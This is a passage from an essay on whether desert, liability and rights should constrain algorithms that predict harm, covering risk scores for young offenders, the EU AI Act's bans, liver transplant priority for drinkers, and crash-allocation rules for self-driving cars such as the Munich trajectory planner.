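Desert and prediction conflict most sharply over young offenders. People in their teens and early twenties tend to be impulsive and easily led by friends, which makes them more likely to commit crimes but also less to blame for them. The United States Supreme Court relied on juveniles' reduced blame when it abolished the death penalty for them in 2005 and mandatory life sentences without parole for them in 2012. In the 2012 case, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that juveniles are "less deserving of the most severe punishments".

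Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, examined how much age contributes to COMPAS, the commercial score at the centre of the dispute over error rates. Its formula is secret, so they tried to reconstruct its violence score from the records of 4,020 defendants in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in scores, criminal history about 20%, and race and gender together about 10%. After allowing for all the other factors, age still added 48 percentage points to the variation explained, and no other factor added more than five. Age mattered less in the score for reoffending of any kind, explaining 27% of the variation by itself.

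These percentages measure how closely the scores follow age, not exactly how much weight the formula gives it. Some of the effect may come from employment, which varies with age and was missing from the records. The distinction matters little to a young defendant, whose score is high either way.

The formulas for other tools are public. Stevenson and Slobogin compared the extra points for being 18 rather than 50 with the points for a criminal record.

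| Tool, as of 2018 | Extra points for being 18 | Points for a criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tool used after conviction | 2 | 2 (three to six arrests) |
| Virginia, fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 (three or more adult felony convictions) |
| Virginia, drug offences | 8 | 5 (three adult felony convictions) |
| Public Safety Assessment, used before trial | 2 | 2 (three or more violent convictions) |

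They imagine two defendants who could easily receive the same COMPAS violence score. James is 18 and faces a charge of possessing marijuana. He has a similar charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. James's score is high mainly because of his age, and Carl's because of what he has done.

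A judge who knows this may still hold James longer to protect the public. Stevenson and Slobogin worry mainly that the judge won't know. A label such as "high risk of violence" sounds like a judgment of someone's character, and judges often consider character when deciding what an offender deserves. A judge may therefore unknowingly blame James more for being young, although hardly anyone thinks youth makes a crime worse.

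A Florida judge made a similar mistake with a mentally ill murderer named Huckaby. The judge accepted that the illness reduced Huckaby's blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the murder was gruesome. In 1977 the state's supreme court reversed the sentence, because the illness had caused the gruesomeness too.

Stevenson and Slobogin propose telling judges which factors contributed most to each score. This would be easy, and judges seem to need it, since only 29% of those surveyed in Virginia said they were very familiar with their state's tool. But a judge who knows that James's score is mostly due to his age must still decide how to balance his higher risk against his lower blame, with no settled practice to follow. In Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn's review of about 60 studies of age and sentencing, older offenders received longer sentences in 40% of the studies and shorter sentences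 in 57%.

### What risk tools do now

American courts generally treat a risk score as one consideration among several. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a sentence given by a judge who had seen a COMPAS score, but warned judges not to let such scores determine sentences. Virginia's guidelines recommend alternatives to prison for non-violent offenders whom the state's tool rates as low risk.

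Scores also affect people after sentencing. Parole boards use them to help decide whom to release. Under the First Step Act of 2018, federal prisoners with low enough scores can generally use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan planned to start testing, on 1 December 2026, a system that predicts violence in order to set prisoners' security levels. State officials expect its predictions to be about 30% more accurate than the current ones, but did not explain the figure in their announcement. Prisoners at higher levels have less freedom of movement and less access to job training and education, so a prisoner could lose these opportunities because of violence he has not committed.

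### Desert as a limit on prediction

Limiting retributivism, a theory developed by the criminologist Norval Morris, gives desert and prediction separate roles. Desert sets the most severe punishment a crime can justify, and sometimes the least severe. Within those limits, a court may pursue other aims, such as preventing crime. *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011) reports that the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, had recommended this approach, and McLeod (2024) describes it as broadly endorsed. Slobogin (2021) proposes a version in which desert fixes a range for each sentence, and an expert parole board uses risk tools to decide how long the offender serves within that range.

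A program can encode this theory as a constraint. Let t be the sentence that minimises expected harm, and let L and U be the shortest and longest sentences that the crime deserves. The program selects t if t lies between L and U. Otherwise it selects whichever limit is closer to t.

With a range of one to three years, Sam gets one year and Leo gets three. Compared with minimising harm without limits, this adds expected harm equal to about 0.10 of a serious crime, less than a third of the increase from giving both men two years. Unlike a weight, the upper limit holds however dangerous Leo is, so he would serve only three years even if his risk were 95%.

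Choosing L and U is the hard part. Legislators and sentencing commissions set the ranges in law, and prosecutors influence which range applies by choosing which charges to bring. If the law allows anything from no prison to ten years for burglary, Sam goes free and Leo serves four years, just as they would if desert had no role.

Ristroph, a law professor, doubts that desert can restrain punishment in practice. Scholars often criticise long sentences for repeat offenders as undeserved, but many supporters of those sentences think the offenders deserve them, so a desert limit set by those supporters would still allow the sentences.

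Some retributivists would allow only much narrower ranges. They argue that worse crimes deserve heavier punishments, and that a legal system has to fit many grades of crime between a small fine and its longest prison sentence, which leaves little room for each grade. If burglary deserves between 22 and 26 months, prediction can change a sentence by four months at most.

When the permitted range is wide, prediction tends to push sentences toward its ends. Leo serves three times as long as Sam for the same crime, which violates comparative desert even though both sentences are within the permitted limits. Morris could reply that desert is too imprecise a standard to rule out either sentence. That is plausible when the difference is a few months, but less so when one partner in a burglary serves two years more than the other.

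The same rule can be harsh on the young. Suppose an 18-year-old's reduced blame halves the sentencing range for burglary, to between six and 18 months. If his risk score is high, he serves 18 months, while a 40-year-old with a low score serves one year for the same crime, despite being more to blame.

Some reformers would use risk scores only to shorten sentences. The legal scholar Christopher Lewis argues that sentencing by risk would still be unjust with this restriction, even if limiting retributivism were correct and the predictions were reliable. The restriction does not remove the inequality. If the normal sentence for burglary is three years and low-risk offenders serve only one, Leo still serves three times as long as Sam. And if Sam's risk is low because he has a steady job and a supportive family, he benefits from advantages that have nothing to do with the burglary.

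A designer who accepts these objections can add a second constraint that limits how much sentences may differ because of risk when people deserve the same sentence. Somebody has to choose this limit too. If it is six months, Leo and Sam might serve 27 and 21 months.

### The European Union's bans

European law also limits prediction. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, instead of weighing their benefits against their harms. One ban covers social scoring, in which a system evaluates people over time using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or to treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

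Both conditions resemble familiar ideas about desert, namely that conduct counts only towards treatment it is relevant to, and that it can justify such treatment only up to a limit.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), for example, a city may not use AI to cut residents' benefits because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. The guidelines do allow an insurer that monitors driving to charge a dangerous driver more, provided the increase is proportionate to the driving.

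Another ban covers AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of "their personality traits and characteristics". It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The guidelines' reason for the ban is that people should be "judged on their actual behaviour". For example, police may not use AI to pick out likely terrorists solely from their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

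This would protect Leo's law-abiding neighbour, but probably not Leo. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover tools that help officials decide on early release, detention before trial or the supervision of offenders, as long as a human bases the decision on relevant facts. Their example of a permitted bail tool uses data on age group, income and employment. The law therefore requires some basis in a person's conduct before officials can rely on a prediction, but it does not then stop youth or poverty from raising the predicted risk. It leaves the length of sentences to national criminal law.

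The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists them among nine prohibited practices. A year after they took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

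EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU's member governments gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June 2026. These postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many of the tools police use to predict reoffending. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027.

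### Fault in medicine

Many doctors and ethicists hold that fault should not affect medical treatment. If a drunk driver and the pedestrian he hit arrive at a hospital together, the staff should first treat whoever is more badly hurt. Liver transplants test this principle, because donated livers are scarce and heavy drinking is a major cause of liver failure. Many transplant programmes have required patients with alcohol-related disease to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. Some people defend such rules by arguing that these patients are to blame for their illness, and others by arguing that they will do badly after a transplant.

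In 1991 the physicians Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that patients with alcohol-related liver failure should have lower priority for liver transplants than people who became ill through no fault of their own. They regarded alcoholism as a disease and blamed patients only for failing to get it treated.

The philosophers Carl Cohen and Martin Benjamin replied in the same issue that hospitals do not penalise other patients whose conduct contributed to their illness. To treat everyone consistently, doctors would have to investigate all their patients' private lives and judge how badly each had behaved.

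Luck is another problem for the argument from fault. Most heavy drinkers never develop cirrhosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. If two people drink equally and only one becomes ill, they are equally at fault, but only one can lose priority for a transplant. The penalty is also disproportionate, since losing priority can be fatal and no decent court would impose a death sentence for drinking.

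A milder proposal would use fault only to break ties between patients with equal need and equal prospects. This would rarely change a decision, but doctors would still have to judge fault, which they could avoid by tossing a coin.

Moss and Siegler also worried that people would donate fewer organs if many livers went to heavy drinkers. A harm minimiser could take this into account, because fewer donations would mean more deaths. But the argument depends on what donors think, whether or not they are right. If donors disliked giving organs to immigrants, the same argument would equally support giving immigrants lower priority.

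### Prognosis and the six-month rule

The argument from prognosis for making patients wait before a liver transplant depends on medical evidence. Some livers recover when patients stop drinking, so the wait can prevent unnecessary transplants. Six months without alcohol may also predict, though only weakly, that a patient will not start drinking again.

Severe alcohol-related hepatitis can destroy the liver within weeks, so waiting for a transplant is often fatal. In 2011 Philippe Mathurin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 26 patients who received early transplants after drugs had failed. Six months later, 77% were alive, compared with 23% of similar patients without transplants. Three eventually started drinking again. A rule requiring six months of sobriety would have excluded all 26 when they needed a liver, and most would probably have died before they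 qualified.

Brian Lee and colleagues published a larger American study in 2018, covering 147 patients who received transplants without the usual wait. They estimated survival at 94% after one year and 84% after three. By the third year, about a third of patients had drunk some alcohol and 17% had drunk persistently. Persistent drinkers were more likely to die, so relapse matters to prognosis.

Doctors had selected these patients carefully, and Mathurin's team required supportive families and a commitment to give up alcohol, so other patients might do worse. Still, the results are strong evidence against a fixed six-month rule, and the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases has advised doctors not to select patients by length of abstinence alone.

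A machine that ranks patients by the years of life a transplant would add could put a drinker first. Suppose he would live ten years after a transplant, or five if he returned to heavy drinking, and he has a 17% chance of returning to it. On average he would live 9.15 years with a transplant. If he would live only six months without one, the transplant adds 8.65 years. It adds only six years for a patient who never drank and who would live ten years with a transplant and four without.

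Someone who would still put the drinker second after seeing these figures is relying on fault or some reason other than prognosis. Hospitals should say openly which reason they use, because better outcomes can remove an objection based on prognosis but not one based on fault.

Selecting patients by prognosis can be unfair in the same way as sentencing by risk. A patient with no family to support him may be more likely to relapse, and so less likely to get a liver, for reasons that are not his fault. Similarly, James's age raises his risk score, though he isn't to blame for his age.

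Courts and hospitals have good reasons to treat desert differently. Punishment responds to wrongdoing, so its severity should depend on what the offender did, whereas a patient's claim to treatment comes from need. Courts also have trials, defence lawyers and appeals to help them establish fault, while a transplant team has little more than a medical history. A sentencing program should therefore use past conduct to limit the sentence that a prediction can justify, and a program that allocates livers should use past drinking only as evidence of how much a transplant would help.

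## Liability for risks people create

A self-driving car that is about to crash has a fraction of a second to act, far less time than a court has to find out what someone did and why. The conduct of the people in its path may still matter, because one of them may have caused the emergency. Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of liability. A person is liable to a harm if, through her own responsible action, she has lost her right not to suffer it, so that imposing it does not wrong her.

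A person is liable to harm only while harming her would protect somebody else. This differs from desert, because someone who deserves punishment still deserves it after the danger has passed. A person can also be liable without being to blame. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may destroy the car to save her own life, even though this kills the driver. The driver did nothing wrong, but unlike the pedestrian, he chose an activity that he knew could endanger others.

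Liability also comes in degrees. The driver's care partly excuses him, so if the pedestrian could save herself in a way that destroys his leg and her finger, she should accept losing the finger. If he was rushing a heart attack patient to hospital, he is probably not liable at all.

### Careless runners and lost runners

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, extends this idea from self-defence to accidents. In his case Reckless, Tom, Dick and Harry race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. She can't stop in time, so she can either hit all three or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking. If the truck kills whoever it hits, minimising expected harm means killing Sven. Kauppinen thinks Ricky should not do this, because the three men created the danger for fun and Sven had no part in it.

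The numbers are the same in Lost Runners. Abe, Ben and Constantine are running a marathon on closed roads when a misleading sign sends them off the route. They jump over a barrier and land in front of Billy's car, and Billy can spare them only by hitting a pedestrian called Ned. Kauppinen thinks Billy should steer towards Ned. The lost runners caused the emergency just as the careless ones did, but they could not have known that they would.

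On Kauppinen's account, a person is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if

- she was in a position to know that her action carried a non-negligible risk of creating it,
- she could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others, and
- she acted voluntarily.

The lost runners fail the first condition. Tom, Dick and Harry would fail the second condition if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack. A motorcyclist without a helmet is not liable either, because riding without one makes a crash deadlier but does not cause it.

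Under Kauppinen's risk-shifting rule, anyone who can shift a risk from a person who isn't liable to someone who is must do so, ideally in proportion to the degree of liability. The rule also forbids shifting the risk the other way. It takes precedence over minimising harm, but harm minimisation decides cases such as Lost Runners, where everyone's rights are intact. The rule is only presumptive. A driver might not have to steer towards her own child, and the threat of a catastrophe could justify harming someone who isn't liable.

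The main argument for the rule is about luck. Tom, Dick and Harry took a gamble and lost, while Sven could not reasonably have expected any danger on the footpath, so it seems unfair for him to suffer for their choice. Kauppinen argues that this unfairness does not depend on who poses the threat. Even if the three men, unlike an attacker, threaten nobody, there would be no risk to distribute without their race. He adds that they have a weaker complaint than Sven would against a rule that endangers them, because they could easily have avoided the danger.

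### Who should bear the risk of a self-driving car?

Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to people who ride in self-driving cars. In Conscientious User, Jerry maintains and updates his car properly, but a freak event sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit Janey or take Jerry into a ravine, and either option carries a high risk of death. The expected harm is about equal, so a minimiser has no reason to prefer one to the other. Kauppinen argues as follows:

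1. Even a careful user of a self-driving car is at least minimally responsible for choosing an activity that may foreseeably endanger people who are not liable, unless the alternatives were unreasonably costly.
2. Anyone responsible in this way is liable to harm, to some degree.
3. So a careful user is liable to a low degree if the danger materialises.
4. A person sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
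5. If nothing else is at stake, a third party who can direct an unavoidable risk at either a liable or a non-liable person must direct it at the liable one.
6. The car's programmer is, and should be, a third party.
7. So the programmer must make the car direct the risk, or most of it, at its user.

The sixth premise matters because people may have some freedom to put their own lives first. A human driver in Jerry's position might not have to steer into the ravine, though Kauppinen leaves this open. The programmer's life is not at stake, so she has no such freedom. Kauppinen also would not let users choose a setting that protects them by endangering a bystander, because choosing it means programming the car to harm an innocent person, and refusing it exposes the user to only a minute chance of death.

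Because Jerry's liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could hold a lottery, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. Software could easily do this in an emergency, though a human driver could not. The numbers are only an illustration, and Kauppinen does not show how to derive them from a degree of liability. The lottery also fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument, because it leaves one person with the whole loss, whereas nobody dies when the pedestrian gives up a finger and the driver a leg. In 1,000 such crashes, the lottery would send about 200 cars at sunbathers like Janey, who had done nothing to lose their right to safety.

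The first premise is the most disputed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a user whose car has crashed acted no differently from other users and was simply unlucky. They conclude that holding her personally responsible for the accident would be wrong. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may remove blame without removing liability.

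Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's view of shared responsibility could support Kauppinen's conclusion. They accept that users are collectively responsible for the general risk of using autonomous cars, and propose that users pay for it through a tax or mandatory insurance. Insurance can spread only the financial cost of a crash. A rule that every car must direct unavoidable danger at its own occupants would at least spread the risk of death among users in advance, since each would accept a small chance of being killed.

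The premise fails for some passengers. Self-driving cars may take children to school and carry disabled people who have no other practical way to travel. Kauppinen's own conditions for liability exclude a child who did not choose the trip and anyone whose alternatives were unreasonably burdensome. A car that detects only that a seat is occupied cannot distinguish these passengers from Jerry.

Fairness gives a separate reason not to put occupants first. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, expects wealthier people to buy self-driving cars before others do. If those cars systematically protected their occupants, they would shift risk onto poorer people in ordinary cars. This argument rules out favouring Jerry but does not show the car should favour Janey.

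### Protecting bystanders

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend pure harm minimisation for cars by appealing to self-interest. They argue that nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, so everyone should want the rule that gives them the best overall chance of escaping injury. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, reply that the same reasoning supports John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever her organs would save two or more patients. The lottery would also raise everyone's chance of survival, but hardly anyone would accept it.

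Hübner and White would minimise harm only among the people already involved in a crash and give special protection to anyone uninvolved. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" without choosing between them. Under the first, a person is uninvolved when she would be unharmed if the car did nothing. Under the second, she is uninvolved if she can reasonably expect to be safe where she is and has not knowingly entered a place with traffic risks. They illustrate the second with a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a picnicker has a stronger claim to protection than five railway workers. A runaway trolley threatens the workers, who were warned of the danger and receive extra pay for it. The mayor could divert the trolley towards the picnicker, whom he invited to have lunch on the other track with a promise that it was safe.

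Both definitions protect Sven, but they give different results in Lost Runners. Under the first, Ned is uninvolved, so Billy must hit the three runners. Under the second, the runners also had good reason to think they were safe, so the distinction does not determine what Billy should do. Kauppinen says Billy should hit Ned. However, a car can detect involvement much more easily than liability, since a map can show where the footpath is.

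German law gives bystanders similar protection. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, the driver of a full school bus is not justified in running over a pedestrian on the pavement to save the passengers, though the law may excuse him. In 2017 a German government ethics commission on automated driving said that people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who have no part in them. If Jerry helps to create the risk by using the car, this rule leads to the same verdict as Kauppinen's, and we don't need to ask how freely Jerry chose to travel.

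The best-known evidence of public opinion comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people chose whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents' preference for sparing more lives was among the strongest. They also moderately preferred sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally over those who were not. This preference was similar in size across the three broad cultural groups of countries that the analysis identified, but it was stronger in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law.

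This finding only loosely supports a rule based on liability. Respondents knew whether pedestrians were breaking the law but not why, so they could not have distinguished a drunk student from a lost marathon runner. Some may also have thought that lawbreakers deserved to be hit. The respondents chose to take part and were not a representative sample. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the survey's format produced its apparent support for valuing some people's lives above others', and that most people prefer equal treatment when they can choose it. Their examples of unequal treatment concern sex, age and wealth, so their objection may not apply to unequal treatment based on conduct.

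### The Munich trajectory planner

Responsibility can enter a car's calculations as a weight. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, notes that the function a car uses to value outcomes can reflect responsibility and fairness as well as harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software from the Technical University of Munich that does this. It plans a path in four steps:

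1. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each would pose to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path on the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for a moment, then starts again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the software works out the collision probabilities from these predictions. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula fitted to American crash records. An important input is the sudden change in a person's speed, which for road user A is

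Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (speed of A relative to B),

where m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The formula also takes account of the angle and area of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person. It ignores age, sex and other personal characteristics. Each person's risk on a path is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment.

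The maximum acceptable risk works as a constraint. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. When every path exceeds the limit, the car moves down to a lower level of validity and considers only risk, ignoring comfort and progress. The limit can therefore keep a car out of some emergencies, but when every path breaches it, the choice depends on the costs. The cost of risk is

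w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R,

where each w is a weight and the four terms are as follows:

- J_B, the total-risk term, is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J_M, the worst-harm term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
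- J_R, the responsibility term, adds up each person's risk multiplied by a number r, which is 0 for someone with no responsibility and must always stay below 1.

The last term is a discount. If r is 0.4 for a careless cyclist, her risk counts for only 60% of its usual amount in the total-risk term. Geisslinger and colleagues keep r below 1 because at 1 her risk would no longer count in that term. They would base r on whether she broke a traffic rule, how much room she had to avoid the collision, and the mass of her vehicle if it has a motor. They leave open how much each violation should count.

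Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The collision results were less clear, since there were few accidents and the ethical and selfish versions did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car.

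Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of their test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. They gave the other principles equal weights only as an example, and they think society should decide the real values.

### How far a discount can protect a bystander

To see what the responsibility term would do in a case like Reckless, suppose the car must hit either n reckless people or one bystander, and everyone it hits would face the same risk R. We consider only the total-risk and responsibility terms. The printed formula divides the total-risk term by the number of road users but doesn't divide the responsibility term. Taken literally, this could make the car prefer paths that increase a responsible person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say the design prevents this, so we divide both terms by the same number.

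Hitting the reckless group then costs n × R × (1 − r), and hitting the bystander costs R, leaving out the weight and the divisor, which are the same for both. The car spares the bystander only if n(1 − r) is less than 1, or

r > 1 − 1/n.

To spare Sven, r must be above 2/3 when there are three runners and above 0.9 when there are ten. Since r is always below 1, a large enough group of reckless people will outweigh one bystander whatever value the designer picks, and at r = 0.9 a group of eleven is large enough.

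The other two terms don't help the bystander. If each person hit would suffer the same harm, the worst-harm term is the same for both options. The equality term can even count against him. Suppose the planner gives total risk and equality the same weight and also counts the driver, who is safe either way. Hitting three people then creates more pairs of people with unequal risks than hitting the bystander alone, so the equality term favours hitting him.

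| Reckless people | r needed with total risk and responsibility only | r needed with the equality term and a safe driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | above 0 |
| 2 | above 0.5 | above 0.83 |
| 3 | above 0.67 | no permitted value |
| 10 | above 0.9 | no permitted value |

With those weights, the planner would hit Sven however reckless the three runners had been.

Kauppinen's rule gives the opposite result. It puts shifting risk to liable people before minimising harm, so Ricky should spare Sven whether there are three runners or 30, unless there are so many that the harm would amount to a catastrophe. Kauppinen does not give the threshold this exception needs.

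A strict priority rule works badly when the risks are unequal. If steering onto the footpath would give Sven a 1% risk of death, and going straight on would give each of the three runners a 90% risk, strict priority would accept 2.7 expected deaths to avoid 0.01. With a discount of r = 0.9, the runners' discounted risks still add up to 0.27, so the car sensibly steers towards the footpath. Kauppinen could reply that his rule is only presumptive and that the runners' liability is limited, but a programmer would have to turn both qualifications into numbers.

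One way to avoid both problems is to discount the risks to reckless people without adding them up. The car could compare Sven's risk with the discounted risk of the worst-placed runner. At r = 0.9, a 90% risk counts as 9%, so the car would spare Sven if his risk were above 9% and endanger him if it were below. The number of runners would make no difference, which some people will find hard to accept when the group is large.

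### Responsibility in newer planners

Recent research has improved how automated cars take account of other people's risks but has paid less attention to who created those risks. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's own point of view. A car may calculate that it can safely overtake through another driver's blind spot, but that driver doesn't know what it will do. They built a planner that can also estimate how uncertain others are about the car's movements, and tested it in 683 simulated scenarios. Balancing everyone's perspectives, rather than considering only the car's, raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A purely altruistic version produced the most risk overall, because it put the car in so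 much danger.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This criticism is less convincing, since the planner's harm formula gives very different results for a pedestrian and a car. Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner has no term for responsibility, but its estimates could help to supply one. Kauppinen's first condition is that the driver could have foreseen the danger, which depends partly on what she could see.

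In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use recorded American traffic to train a driving system by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards. The rewards cover speed, progress, comfort and collisions. A separate ethical-risk score uses the total-risk, equality and worst-harm terms from the Munich planner, and training aims to keep this score below a set limit. The system reduced ethical risk compared with simpler versions. But they left out the responsibility term, so a pedestrian who runs into the road for a bet counts the same in the score as one who crosses carefully.

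### Can a car recognise recklessness?

Kauppinen doubts that cars will soon be able to apply his rule, because it requires them to judge what people knew and why they acted. He thinks humans are fairly good at this. For example, we resent a passenger who bumps into us through carelessness but not one who loses his balance. He therefore sees a reason to limit self-driving in places with many pedestrians, or to require people to drive there themselves, even if this leads to more accidents overall.

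Someone who can judge people on a train may not be able to do so half a second before a crash. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* observes that drivers in real emergencies often react by reflex, with no chance to deliberate. If so, a human driver would rarely spare the right person except by luck, and Kauppinen's proposal would lead to more deaths for little gain in justice.

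Better software would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the car may not be able to observe the relevant facts. A car that has not seen the misleading sign can't easily tell lost runners from careless ones unless it has data on the marathon. It could allow for its uncertainty by multiplying r by the probability that the runners are reckless. If r is 0.9 for reckless people and 0 for innocent ones, the car must be at least about 74% sure that the runners are reckless before it spares Sven rather than three runners (0.74 × 0.9 is about 2/3).

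The Munich planner uses traffic rules as a substitute for such judgements. It calculates where each road user could legally go and assigns them responsibility for collisions outside that area. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that this cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life. Breaking a rule can also be the considerate choice. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where it must not cross the double yellow lines. The experts put safety first and were flexible about the rules. A planner that equated rule-breaking with responsibility would penalise a driver who crossed the lines to give the cyclist more room.

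The law also restricts the evidence a car may use. The German ethics commission ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age in unavoidable accidents, though it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving and the European Union's 2022 technical rules for automated vehicles both forbid weighting lives by personal characteristics. Recklessness is a kind of conduct, so these rules do not clearly prevent a car from taking it into account. But in Kauppinen's story, Ricky relies partly on the three men's appearance to realise what they are doing. A car that learned to recognise recklessness in the same way might rate young men in party clothes as more likely to be at fault, and its estimate of responsibility would depend on characteristics that the law requires it to ignore.

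## Rights

A person who is liable to harm has lost a right not to suffer it. But a machine that minimises expected harm will also harm people who have lost no rights. Suppose five patients will die today without transplants, and a healthy man who has come in for a check-up could supply all the organs they need. If a surgeon kills him and shares out his organs, one person dies instead of five.

Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not kill the man. A harm minimiser can partly agree, because if surgeons did this, people would avoid hospitals and some would die of untreated illness. But if nobody would ever find out, killing him would result in less total harm, and most people still think it would be wrong. They think he has a right not to be killed, a protection that ordinary gains to others do not justify overriding.

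### Side constraints

Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that a theory can include rights in two ways. It can treat violations as bad outcomes to be minimised, an approach he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Or it can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations.

Both approaches protect the man in the hospital, because killing him would violate a right, while the patients' diseases violate nobody's rights. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) describes a case where the approaches conflict, in which somebody else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. A utilitarianism of rights requires you to kill, since one violation is better than two, but a side constraint forbids it.

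Side constraints can seem paradoxical because they forbid killing an innocent person even when doing so would prevent more such killings. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that the puzzle comes from reading the rule against killing as a ban on bringing about a state of affairs in which somebody has been killed. On that reading, it is unclear why it should matter who did the killing. But the rule can apply directly to acts. On one such view, the victim is entitled to demand that anyone about to kill her stop, and this demand does not depend on how many other killings occur.

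### Can a baseline do the work of a right?

A machine that minimises harm might still spare the healthy man if its designer chooses the right default against which to measure harm. Beckers and colleagues suggest this for a version of the case in which the man is called Billy. Health scores 1, death scores 0, and harm is the shortfall from the default. If the default for everyone is health, leaving Billy alone does a harm of 5 and killing him does a harm of 1, so the machine kills him. But if the default for the five patients is death, because that is what they can expect without Billy's organs, then leaving him alone does no harm and the machine spares him.

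That default is hard to justify. Suppose the hospital has a drug that would cure all five patients. If their default is 0, leaving the drug on the shelf counts as no harm. To get sensible verdicts, the designer must set the default at 1 when the cure is a drug and at 0 when it requires Billy's body, although the patients are equally ill in both cases. The defaults differ because the patients have a claim to the hospital's medicine but no right to Billy's body. The designer therefore has to settle who has which rights before choosing the default.

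People also disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life. Beckers and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about the right default, but a designer still has to choose one.

Even a well-chosen default leaves some rights out. If the surgeon takes a little of Billy's blood for research while Billy is asleep, and Billy never notices, his wellbeing stays at the default and the harm is zero. Most people would still say that the surgeon violated Billy's rights.

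The default also cannot give the machine a constraint against killing, because the machine still compares total harms. Suppose a murderer will kill five healthy people unless the machine kills Billy. All six have a default of 1, so killing Billy does a harm of 1 and refusing does a harm of 5. The machine therefore kills Billy to prevent the murders, although the default can stop it from using him to cure diseases.

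### Turning verdicts into a ranking

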